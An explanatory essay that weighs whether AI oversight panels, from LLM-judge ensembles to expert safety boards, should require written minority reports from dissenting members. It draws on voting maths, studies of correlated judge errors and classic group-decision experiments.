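# Requiring minority reports from dissenting members of AI oversight panels

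## What is a minority report, and where would an AI oversight panel use one?

A minority report is a document in which the members who lost a vote argue for their verdict. Judges on many appeal courts publish dissenting opinions, and members of official inquiries sometimes write their own report when they cannot endorse the main one. AI oversight panels also vote, but they usually record only the count and not the minority's reasons. A panel could require dissenting members to write down those reasons and argue for them. Whether this would help catch more unsafe systems or mostly produce paperwork depends on how often a lone dissenter is right, and on who reads the report and when.

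Suppose an AI coding agent has rewritten the part of a web service that handles file uploads. Before the change goes live, five evaluators each judge whether it is safe. Four pass it, but the fifth flags it because, under one rarely used setting, the new code seems to skip the check on who may open an uploaded file. If the fifth evaluator is right, a majority vote puts a security hole into the service. If the fifth is wrong, perhaps because nobody can switch that setting on any more, stopping the change wastes time, and people will take the next flag less seriously.

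The five evaluators form an oversight panel, which is a group of people, AI models or both that judges the outputs, behaviour or release of an AI system. The fifth is an outlier evaluator, a member whose verdict differs from most of the panel's. An outlier may be right, for example as the only member who opened the configuration file, or wrong, as the only one who misread it.

### The panels that exist now

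An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares the outputs of AI systems. Older automatic metrics compared an output word by word with a human-written reference and missed much of its meaning, so developers turned to language models as graders. But a single judge has biases. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists a preference for the judge's own writing, sensitivity to the order of the answers, and preferences about style. Researchers therefore combine several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers the same prompt and let the majority decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When a model on a panel like this disagrees with the majority, there is little record of its dissent besides its vote.

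A hundred people labelled every item in that study, and Kohli used the majority label as the answer key, so a rater in the minority counts as wrong, however good the reason. Human panels whose members talk to one another are much smaller. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between two AI models about a scientific or technical claim, then discussed it in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator.

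The same study includes a mixed panel, in which one person deliberates with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each member gets three turns of at most 50 words. Models can also far outnumber people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and 26 language models grade the same answers to the Thai bar exam. If the models' grades counted equally, an examiner who disagrees with both human colleagues could be a minority of one in 29 rather than one in three.

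Expert boards work at the other end of the process, where a company or regulator decides what to do about a whole model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leadership appoints the members, the chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and leadership then decides on the release. A committee of the board of directors can review these decisions, and the board may reverse them. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decision and reasoning, but doesn't provide a way for a member who disagrees with the chair to record a separate view.

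Those rules are changing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers readers to them for the details of deployment decisions, but in August the company was preparing a new version of the rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The group was still in place in October, when three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired addressed an open letter to it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that staff used to be able to disagree openly and that the handling of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only their side of a dispute, but it is relevant to any duty to dissent because a written objection identifies the person who made it.

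The European Union has a public counterpart, a scientific panel that advises on enforcing its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), it has 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets a different threshold for each thing that they might want to do:

- A formal alert to the EU's AI Office about a model needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 of 60.
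- A request that the Commission demand information from a developer needs a third of them, or 20.
- Three members are enough to ask for a public hearing with stakeholders.

So a minority of this panel can start an inquiry but cannot raise the alarm. The regulation has no rule on recording the views of members who lose a vote. It leaves voting to the panel's own rules of procedure and allows a silence procedure, under which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects in time. A silence procedure lets members say nothing, whereas a duty to record disagreement would make dissenters put theirs in writing.

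### Genuine, assigned and required dissent

Genuine dissent comes from a member who holds the minority view. The fifth evaluator's flag is genuine because that evaluator read the code and concluded that it was unsafe. Assigned dissent comes from a member who was told to argue against the group, such as a devil's advocate. If all five evaluators had passed the change and the chair had then asked one of them to make the best case against it, that evaluator's dissent would be assigned.

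A required minority report obliges evaluators who already disagree with the majority to argue their case, whereas an ordinary right to dissent lets them choose whether to do so. The fifth evaluator, having flagged the change, must now explain which setting is the problem, which check is missing and what an attacker could do with it. The rule doesn't require evaluators to argue for a view they don't hold.

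A required report therefore differs from a devil's advocate, although both produce a written objection. A devil's advocate argues even when the panel is unanimous, and so can raise a problem that no member had noticed. A unanimous panel produces no required report, because it has no outlier to write one. When there is a report, its author believes the objection and can explain what prompted it, whereas an advocate has to look for reasons. Most experiments on dissent compare genuine dissenters, who speak up voluntarily, with assigned devil's advocates. The author of a required report is sincere like a genuine dissenter but required to argue like an advocate, so findings about either can only suggest how required reports would work.

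Requiring a minority report also gives a dissenter a reason to drop the dissent. If reports were optional, an evaluator who didn't want to write one could still flag a problem without explaining it. When they are required, the evaluator can avoid writing by changing the verdict to "safe", and then the panel loses both the flag and the argument. How often people or models would do this is an empirical question, but requiring reasons only from the minority plainly makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A panel could weaken the incentive to switch by collecting verdicts in secret and making them final before anyone learns who has to write.

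Genuine dissent is harder to define for language models. Carro and colleagues use standing instructions to give most of their LLM judges a general belief about the topic, which is true for some judges and false for others. Each judge then reaches a verdict and argues for it. This resembles genuine dissent because nobody dictates the verdict, but the researchers chose the belief behind it. Dissent from the two models on their mixed panel is more clearly assigned, because each is told to argue for one of the two statements, while the person on the panel argues his or her own view. A workable test is to call a model's dissent genuine if the model reached its verdict from the material itself, before seeing the others' votes and without being told which side to take.

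### Two audiences for the same report

The fifth evaluator's report could go to the other four before the final vote, or after the vote to someone outside the panel, such as the engineer who decides whether the change goes live. Because these readers are in different positions, a report that works on one may not work on the other.

Reports to the panel are part of deliberation, in which members read and answer one another's arguments before a final verdict. The LLM panels of Carro and colleagues deliberate in three rounds. The judges share their key points, respond to one another, and give their verdicts after reading the whole exchange. This is close to requiring a minority report, except that the majority must argue too. The readers of such a report have already taken a position, and they outnumber its author. But they can reply, and if the unusual setting is in fact dead code, one of them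 may know that and settle the matter in a sentence.

Deliberation matters most when the relevant knowledge is scattered. A hidden profile is a task whose right answer appears only when members pool facts that each of them holds alone. The code change would be a hidden profile if only the fifth evaluator knew that the new code skips the check, only one other evaluator knew that a hospital still uses the old setting, and neither fact seemed decisive without the other. The fifth evaluator's report would reveal only the first fact. The panel would learn the second only if the other evaluator read the report and responded, which is an argument for circulating the report before the vote.

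An outside decision-maker has no earlier vote to defend. Scientific conferences have long used such decision-makers in peer review, and *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) recreates the process with AI agents, using real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An area-chair agent reads the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply, then writes a summary with a recommendation. A program-chair agent gets all of this and makes the final decision. In one version the reviewers split three to one, as they did in reality. The area chair is supposed to judge the strength of the reviewers' arguments by checking them against the paper, not count how many reviewers lean each way. A minority report is useful to an outside reader only if that reader accepts a similar duty.

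A dissent may also be distorted or lost when somebody summarises the panel's work for the decision-maker. In another scenario in the study, an agent writes a parliamentary committee's report from the evidence of witnesses, and the researchers check whether each claim keeps the limits the witness placed on it, loses them, or is left out. In the panel's case, "unsafe under one rarely used setting" may reach the engineer as "unsafe", a broader claim that is easy to refute. If the dissenter's report does arrive but the majority has written nothing, the engineer has only one adviser's argument for one answer, which may be right or wrong. Researchers who study debate between AI systems call that set-up consultancy and treat it as the baseline that a two-sided debate ought to beat.

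### What a panel can do with the flag

If four panel members pass a change and one flags it, the panel can outvote the dissenter, let the dissenter speak, require a dissenting report, let the single flag block the change, or send the case to another reviewer.

Outvoting the dissenter is the easiest choice and a common default for LLM judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the majority verdict wins and the panel's agreement rate is the share of all pairs of judges who gave the same verdict. If four of five evaluators pass a change and one flags it, the change goes through with an agreement rate of 0.6, because six of the ten pairs agree. That number shows that the evaluators disagreed, but not what they disagreed about.

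When a panel gives scores, averaging can hide even the dissenter's score. Suppose the five evaluators rate the change for safety out of ten and answer 9, 9, 8, 9 and 2. The mean is 7.4, the median is 9, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores is about 8.7. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, offers all three kinds of average and runs a statistical test for outliers to find "rogue judges", but it also shows each judge's score and reasoning and treats a wide spread as a sign of a contested case. An outlier can also be lost earlier, when researchers choose the judge. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) compared five LLM judges on a sample and made one of them the main judge because it was close to the centre of the panel. This is a sensible way to get typical labels, but it leaves the outlying judges with no vote on most items.

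A panel can allow dissenters to explain their disagreement without requiring them to. This adds little burden, but confident or stubborn members will use the option more than hesitant ones, and nobody can tell whether a dissenter who stays quiet has no argument or just doesn't want to make one.

A required report closes that gap, but so far the rule places an obligation only on the dissenter. A case in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) shows why the reader should have one too. Three AI specialists examined a scan. The radiology agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles, while the cardiology and internal-medicine agents called them normal. The agent in charge noted the disagreement and the relevance of imaging expertise, but sided with the other two because they were the majority. The dissent stayed in the record, but no one was obliged to look at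 the image again. For the code change, such an obligation might require someone in the majority to run the upload under the disputed setting before the pass stands.

Letting the flag block the change gives the panel a minority veto, which means that a small number of negative verdicts, here a single one, is enough to reject an output. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines panels of LLM judges that accept database code only if every judge agrees. Under this rule, the fifth evaluator can block the change without giving an argument. That protects a dissenter who is right but writes badly, but it also lets a careless one block the change. OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group no such veto. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

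The remaining choice is to send the case to another reviewer, usually a stronger model or a human expert. *Who judges the judges?* describes a scheme by Jung and colleagues that passes a case from cheaper judges to stronger ones when a judge's own confidence is too low, and points out that disagreement between judges plays no part. Under that scheme, the code change would not be referred if all five evaluators were confident. It would be referred under a rule that covered every split vote. Seeing the fifth evaluator's reasons would help the new reviewer start faster, but would also make the new review less independent.

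## How often is a lone dissenter right?

The usual case for outvoting a lone dissenter rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a panel votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%, and members vote independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the modern form of the theorem, in which the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right in about 90% of cases with three members, 94% with five and 98% with nine.

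Members in this model reach their verdicts alone, without arguing, so every dissent is genuine but consists only of a vote. A panel can therefore use the theorem to work out how much weight a dissenting vote deserves before the dissenter explains it.

### The odds against a single vote

The theorem gives the majority's reliability over all cases, but the panel reviewing the code change has a particular case in front of it, with four passes and one flag. Assume that safe and unsafe changes are equally common and that evaluators are equally accurate on both. Either the dissenter is right and the other four are wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)^4, or the dissenter is wrong and the other four are right, which has probability (1 − p)p^4. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the dissenter is right. For a panel of n evaluators, those odds are

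p(1 − p)^(n − 1) / [(1 − p)p^(n − 1)] = ((1 − p)/p)^(n − 2)

The exponent is n − 2 because the dissenter's vote cancels one of the majority's n − 1 votes. On a panel of three, one vote remains, so the dissenter is right as often as a single evaluator is wrong, which is 20% of the time at p = 0.8. On a panel of five, three votes remain, and at the same p the odds that the dissenter is right fall to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%.

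If five evaluators judged 1,000 cases independently and each was right 80% of the time, there would be a lone dissenter in about 416 cases, and the dissenter would be right in about six of them. A rule requiring reports from lone dissenters would therefore mostly produce reports from evaluators who are wrong. It would also miss most of the panel's mistakes unless it covered minorities of two, because in about 51 cases three wrong evaluators would outvote two right ones.

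### When evaluators are barely better than chance

These figures depend heavily on p. At p = 0.6, a lone dissenter is right 40% of the time on a panel of three and 23% of the time on a panel of five. At p = 0.5, the votes carry no information, so the dissenter is right half the time however many people disagree. In an experiment discussed later with vetoes and second looks, the minority was correct in 25.5% of 2–1 splits, about what the formula gives for evaluators who are right three times in four.

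An accuracy of 0.6 is realistic for some of the work that AI developers would like models to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Scores from researchers who were not part of that researcher's discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and almost all the other models were statistically hard to tell from guessing.

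With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Still, two of the best models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance here. A panel of five models like these should take a lone dissent on a research proposal seriously. A panel of five researchers who judged independently and were each right 77% of the time would have much less reason to, because their lone dissenter would be right only 2.6% of the time.

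"Right" here means agreeing with a confident researcher. Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more effort. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web.

The researchers' discussions also give an early hint of how argument affects judgment. Baig and colleagues found that a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched those of researchers in another pair 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. Among preferences held with strong confidence, however, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion may have improved these judgments, or it may only have helped researchers to recognise which were sound. The researchers really disagreed and discussion was part of their job, but both members of each pair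 had to take part, so this doesn't test a duty that falls only on the dissenter.

### Shared blind spots

The models in that study also shared a weakness. Each proposal answered a prompt about a research problem, and the models focused on how well it did so, although the instructions told evaluators not to. When the researchers removed the prompt, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt. A panel of such models would tend to make the same mistake, whereas the jury theorem assumes that members err independently.

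Even a rare shared blind spot makes a lone dissenter more likely to be right. Suppose five evaluators are each right 80% of the time on most items, but share a blind spot on 5% of items that cuts each one's accuracy to 20%. Over 1,000 cases, the blind spot affects 50. In about 20 of those, four evaluators are wrong and one is right. The other 950 cases add about six more lone dissenters who are right. The panel still splits four to one in 416 cases, so a lone dissenter is right about 6.4% of the time, up from 1.5% without the blind spot. Lower average accuracy explains little of this increase, because with five independent evaluators of the same average accuracy, 77%, a lone dissenter would be right only 2.6% of the time. In another 16 of the 50 cases, all five evaluators are wrong, so there is no dissenter to write a minority report.

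Kohli measured how much real LLM judges err together. The nine judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three collections of language problems, with equal numbers of items on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, and then used the average correlation, φ, to estimate how many independent votes the k judges were worth:

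effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges are worth nine votes if φ is zero and a single vote if it is one. On the main collection φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. The estimate stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 votes on the other two collections and on a separate task of choosing the better of two answers. Groups of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

This reduced the panel's accuracy. On the main collection, nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. On the other two collections, the best member was more accurate than the panel. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, apart from one unstable method that helped on some data and hurt on others. Mixing developers did not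 solve the problem either, since the two judges with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli asked all nine to reason step by step before answering, their errors became more alike, and the panel fell to 1.94 effective votes.

The judges were unanimous on 319 items in the main collection and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. At least one judge disagreed on the other 681 items, and the majority was right on only 63.1% of those.

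Kohli's counts imply that the panel returned about 280 wrong verdicts, and that at least one judge had the right answer in about 229 of those cases. But requiring dissenters to write reports would have meant reports on two thirds of all items. On 22 of those items all nine judges were wrong, so the dissenting reports would also have misled the reader.

These counts combine lone dissenters with larger minorities. The task was to choose a label, and Kohli expects that the correlation may differ for code review. The dissent was genuine in that each judge answered without seeing the other votes, but no judge had to defend an answer that the majority rejected.

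Votes can agree for different reasons, so it also matters whether models make the same criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The overlap in criticisms was 21.0% for pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. Kim and colleagues conclude that a panel of AI reviewers would probably reduce the diversity of perspectives. But about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no similar counterpart in the human reviews, so the first AI member might add a good deal to a human panel, and a third AI member might add less.

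The low human figure points to a problem with counting votes. If two human reviewers of the same paper rarely raise the same point, most criticisms start as a minority of one. The other reviewers may never have thought of the criticism, so their silence doesn't mean they rejected it. Similarly, four passes are strong evidence against the fifth evaluator's flag only if the other four evaluators looked at the disputed upload setting. The formula counts four votes against the flag whether or not they did.

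### A lone flag and a lone pass

The formula also assumes that evaluators recognise safe and unsafe outputs equally well. Some LLM judges are far more lenient than that. Suppose each judge passes 96% of valid outputs but catches only 25% of invalid ones, rates that researchers have observed in practice, and suppose 80% of outputs are valid. Five independent judges look at 1,000 outputs:

- Exactly one judge flags 136 of the 800 valid outputs and 79 of the 200 invalid ones. A lone flag therefore means about a 37% chance that the output is invalid.
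- No judge flags 652 of the valid outputs and 47 of the invalid ones. A unanimous pass therefore still leaves about a 7% chance.

Two flags would raise the chance to about 82%, but a majority vote would still pass the output. If four judges flag an output and one passes it, the lone dissenter is right about once in 300 times. Because these judges flag so rarely, a flag is much stronger evidence than a pass. A panel of lenient judges could reasonably require a report from a lone member who flags an output but not from a lone member who passes one.

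This calculation treats the judges' verdicts as independent, given whether the output is valid. If they tend to miss the same invalid outputs, more than 47 will get through without a flag.

### What a report is worth

A report can be worth writing even if its author is usually wrong, provided that mistakes are expensive and readers can tell a good objection from a bad one. The value of a report, compared with simply outvoting the dissenter, is

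V = πsG − (1 − π)fH − k

Here π is the chance that the dissenter is right. The report overturns the majority's verdict with probability s if the dissenter is right and f if the dissenter is wrong. G is the gain from correcting a wrong verdict, H is the loss from overturning a correct one, and k is the burden of writing and reading the report.

The code-change example assumes that stopping a security hole saves 100 hours of engineers' time, stopping a harmless change wastes 10, and the report takes one. It also assumes that a correct report succeeds half the time and a mistaken one a fifth of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the answer depends on π. The last column of the table instead gives the value of s/f at which a report breaks even if both kinds of error are equally harmful and the report takes no time.

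| Panel with one dissenter | Chance the dissenter is right (π) | Value of the report in hours (V) | Break-even s/f if G = H and k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent evaluators, 80% accurate | 1.5% | −2.2 | 64 |
| The same five with a shared blind spot on 5% of items | 6.4% | 0.3 | 15 |
| Five independent evaluators, 60% accurate | 23% | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Five lenient judges, one of whom flags | 37% | 16.1 | 1.7 |
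| Three independent evaluators, 60% accurate | 40% | 17.8 | 1.5 |

In the first row, a report would have to be 64 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one, which would be hard for any report to achieve. In the last two rows, it would only have to be somewhat more likely to overturn a wrong verdict than a right one.

A panel can estimate π from past cases with known answers, and G, H and k from the decision at hand. But s and f depend on how people and models respond to arguments. A more persuasive dissenter may raise both, which helps only if the gain from a higher s exceeds the loss from a higher f. The experiments on human groups and AI panels discussed below mainly provide evidence about s and f. The formula also assumes that a member has already dissented. If a duty to write makes hesitant members change their votes, the remaining dissenters may be right more often,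 but the panel loses flags, and V doesn't include that loss.

### What a reader learns from a split

A panel can divide without having failed, as Sasahara and colleagues show, but an outside reader may see the division before reading any argument and take it as a sign of failure. They count a panel as visibly split only when at least two advisers take each side, because even an ideal panel will often have a lone dissenter. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel is visibly split on about 61% of questions.

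When advisers are less accurate, splits can become more common than correct majorities. This never happens if each adviser is right at least 80% of the time. At 70% accuracy it first happens with 14 advisers, and at 60% with six. A divided panel may still have a correct majority.

The size of the minority is evidence of how likely the majority is to be right. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. The dissenter formula also gives 84.5%, because six votes on each side cancel and two are left over. A user who hears only that "the advisers disagreed" learns much less. Advisers who are right 70% of the time split as often as advisers who are right 30% of the time, so a split alone doesn't show which side to believe. A reader of a minority report should therefore also see the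 vote count and some indication of how often such a panel divides.

Too little disagreement can be a warning sign. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would split on about 95% of questions. In simulations where Sasahara and colleagues gave the advisers strongly correlated errors, they split on only 63%. All 14 were wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in twenty million for independent advisers. If a panel rarely produces a minority report, its questions may be easy, or its members may be making the same mistakes.

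Sasahara and colleagues derived these results from a mathematical model of votes and left the reactions of real users to future experiments. They do cite a 2026 study by Tsuchiya and Baba in which a single dissent on a panel of AI advisers made people conform less, while wider disagreement confused them. Sasahara and colleagues advise keeping a minority's warning visible if it identifies a potentially serious risk, even when the system presents one reconciled answer. In the value formula, a large G can justify showing a warning that is probably wrong.

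### Questions of value

All these calculations assume that each question has a correct answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions with two defensible answers, such as moral dilemmas, cultural norms and matters of taste. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but they took a side much more often when they judged two opposing answers or a debate, even though they could have declared a tie. When judging debates, they also tended to keep their initial position regardless of which models were debating.

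A panel of LLM judges can therefore produce a majority and an outlier on a question that has no right answer, where π is meaningless. A minority report can still show a decision-maker that the panel's members weigh things differently, but the panel shouldn't count the dissent as an error or lower its estimate of that evaluator's accuracy because of it. Sasahara and colleagues argue that when a system answers millions of queries, treating a contested question as settled can hide legitimate disagreement from many people. They think deciding which questions have a correct answer is a matter of governance and shouldn't be left to an AI system alone.

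It is often hard to tell whether people disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they hold different views. Kim and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. In some cases a committee may have missed a flaw, while in others the two may have had different views of what makes a paper worth publishing.

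Verdicts on AI systems can mix questions of fact with judgments about risk. An engineer can find out whether new upload code skips a permission check by running it. The panel may also have to decide whether a security flaw that appears only under a rarely used setting is bad enough to delay a release, which depends partly on how much risk to accept. If a report separates the factual claim from the judgment about risk, the engineer can test the claim first, and nobody needs to argue about the risk if the check is there.

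## Does genuine disagreement improve group decisions?

Dissenters have to disagree openly before they can change anyone's mind, and many people don't. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which a student sat with six to eight others while each said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were secretly working with Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 students repeated the majority's mistake in 36.8% of their answers.

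In Asch's experiment, some students gave the majority's answer nearly every time, while about a quarter never gave in. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present such results, objects that people cite the experiment as proof of conformity although about two thirds of the answers were independent. For an oversight panel, the relevant figure is the withholding rate, or how often an evaluator who privately disagrees states the majority's answer instead. Asch's 36.8% is an upper limit on that rate, because some students who gave in had come to believe that the others were right. Others who gave in took their disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide.

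When one other person gave the right answers, students made only a quarter as many mistakes as when they faced a unanimous majority. Their errors also fell, to 9%, when Asch had one person pick a line that was further off than the majority's. So even a mistaken minority report might encourage another doubter to speak up, if the panel reads it before the final vote.

In one version of the experiment, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. The student then made mistakes about as often as if there had never been an ally. Mistakes rose less when the ally left the room with an excuse. An evaluator who withdraws a flag to avoid writing a report might similarly discourage a colleague with the same doubt.

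The students' dissent was genuine. Their ally was sometimes another real participant and sometimes one of Asch's helpers, but the students couldn't tell which, so even the helpers' assigned dissent looked genuine. Nobody had to give reasons. Some students kept disagreeing even after they had come to think the majority was right, because they felt obliged "to call the play as they saw it". A rule that makes reporting disagreement part of the job might strengthen that sense of obligation, although Asch didn't test such a rule.

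### Why a minority might make others think

Asch's experiments concern people under pressure from a majority, while two later theories describe how a minority influences everyone else. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) summarises both theories. The psychologist Serge Moscovici argued in 1980 that people who meet a minority view start to check the evidence for that view and for their own. Charlan Nemeth argued in 1986 that they also think more widely and consider options that neither they nor the minority had proposed.

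In the code-change example, Moscovici's account predicts that the fifth evaluator's flag would make the other four check the disputed upload setting. On Nemeth's account, they might also look through the rest of the code and find a different security hole, so even a mistaken report can be useful.

In experiments by Nemeth and others, people produced more and better solutions to problems after encountering a dissenting opinion. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that these participants often encountered it alone, for example on paper, and that arguing about it in a group may be different. Reading a minority report alone is more like those experiments than like a group discussion. But even if a reader finds a better solution, the panel won't necessarily make a better decision.

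### Facts that never come up

To test whether disagreement improves decisions, researchers need a task with a known right answer that groups often miss. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) became the model for these tasks, which are called hidden profiles. Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four each, and every candidate had four bad points. In some groups, every member read all the points. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, so A looked weak to everyone although the group as a whole knew all eight good points.

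When every member had full information, 83% of groups chose A, but only 18% did when A's good points were divided among the members. Discussion tended to reinforce members' first impressions when it should have corrected them. In groups whose members had mostly read favourable things about B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards.

Part of the reason is probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Stasser and Titus also expected people to mention mainly the facts that supported the candidate they already preferred.

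In some groups, two members read material that favoured B and two read material that favoured C, in the hope that arguing would bring out the facts about A. Two of these 17 groups (12%) chose A, compared with five of the 21 groups (24%) in which everyone's material favoured B. The difference is too small to show that conflict did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

Their results look especially bad for lone dissenters. Across all conditions, 25 groups started out split three to one, and the lone member's candidate never won. All seven groups that found candidate A from scattered facts had at least two members who preferred A from the start. These preferences were genuine, since the students wrote them down privately before meeting, but nobody had to argue for them.

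Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by choosing what each member read, but people often preferred a different candidate from the one their material favoured. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report a later calculation that at most 15 of the 57 groups began with the intended mix of preferences, so many of the "conflict" groups may not have disagreed as intended.

### Building groups that disagree

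Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring people's preferences first and forming the groups afterwards. Students played members of an airline's selection committee choosing one of four pilots. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student's information sheet listed only three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each rival. In pretests, 87% of students with full information picked the best candidate, compared with 11% of those with a partial sheet.

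The students studied their sheets for 25 minutes, privately wrote down a choice and handed everything back. The experimenters used these choices to form groups of three. They told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew some things the others didn't. The groups had no time limit, but their decision had to be unanimous. The analysis covers 135 groups, including 19 whose members had all received full information.

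| Members' choices before discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Two prefer one wrong candidate, one prefers another | 26 | 7 (27%) |
| Each prefers a different wrong candidate | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Two prefer one wrong candidate, one prefers the best | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Two prefer different wrong candidates, one prefers the best | 22 | 13 (59%) |
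| All three have full information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

When information was scattered among group members, 7% of groups without dissent found the best candidate. That rose to 26% when members disagreed but none advocated the best candidate, and to 62% when they disagreed and someone did. The results were almost the same whether one member disagreed with two or all three disagreed with one another.

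In 20 groups, one member preferred the best candidate and the other two agreed on a wrong one. These groups most resemble an oversight panel with a lone dissenter who is right. A majority vote would have produced the wrong answer in all 20, but 13 chose correctly after a discussion. The dissenter had no more information than the other two and couldn't prove the case alone, so the group had to assemble the proof from what all three knew.

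This is good evidence against outvoting a dissenter without discussion, at least when knowledge is spread across members, but weaker evidence for requiring a report. Although the dissent was genuine, members could argue as much or as little as they liked. The unanimity rule also meant that the other two couldn't finish without the dissenter's agreement. Most panel members lack that power, and under majority vote the other two could have stopped listening to the dissenter.

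The evidence that groups benefit from having an advocate for the right answer is statistically strong, but the benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Assignment also wasn't fully random, since the experimenters couldn't control which students would prefer the best candidate. Those students may have been unusually good judges as well as advocates of the right answer.

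An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe, also gives reason for caution. Only 5% of groups with a lone dissenter solved a hidden profile, compared with none of the unanimous groups and 50% of the groups in which all three members disagreed. The best option had a smaller lead over its rivals than in the later experiment, so groups probably had to bring out more facts to recognise it. A lone dissenter may therefore help most when the right answer becomes obvious once the group combines its facts.

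### How a mistaken dissenter can help

Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, while unanimous groups talked for 15. The groups with disagreement mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% for unanimous groups, and repeated each fact they mentioned about twice as often. One unanimous group ended its discussion without exchanging any facts, once its members found that they preferred the same candidate.

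Disagreement also made the discussion more balanced. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured how much groups favoured facts that everyone already knew and facts that supported the speaker's own choice. Groups with dissent scored 0.55 and unanimous groups scored 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 means no bias.

Groups whose members disagreed at the start brought up more of the facts about the best candidate, which helps to explain how a dissenter who was wrong could lead a group to the right answer. Unanimous groups brought up 46% of these facts, groups that disagreed but had no advocate for the best candidate brought up 58%, and groups with an advocate brought up 77%. Once the researchers accounted for how much each group discussed the best candidate, initial disagreement added little to their predictions of the group's success.

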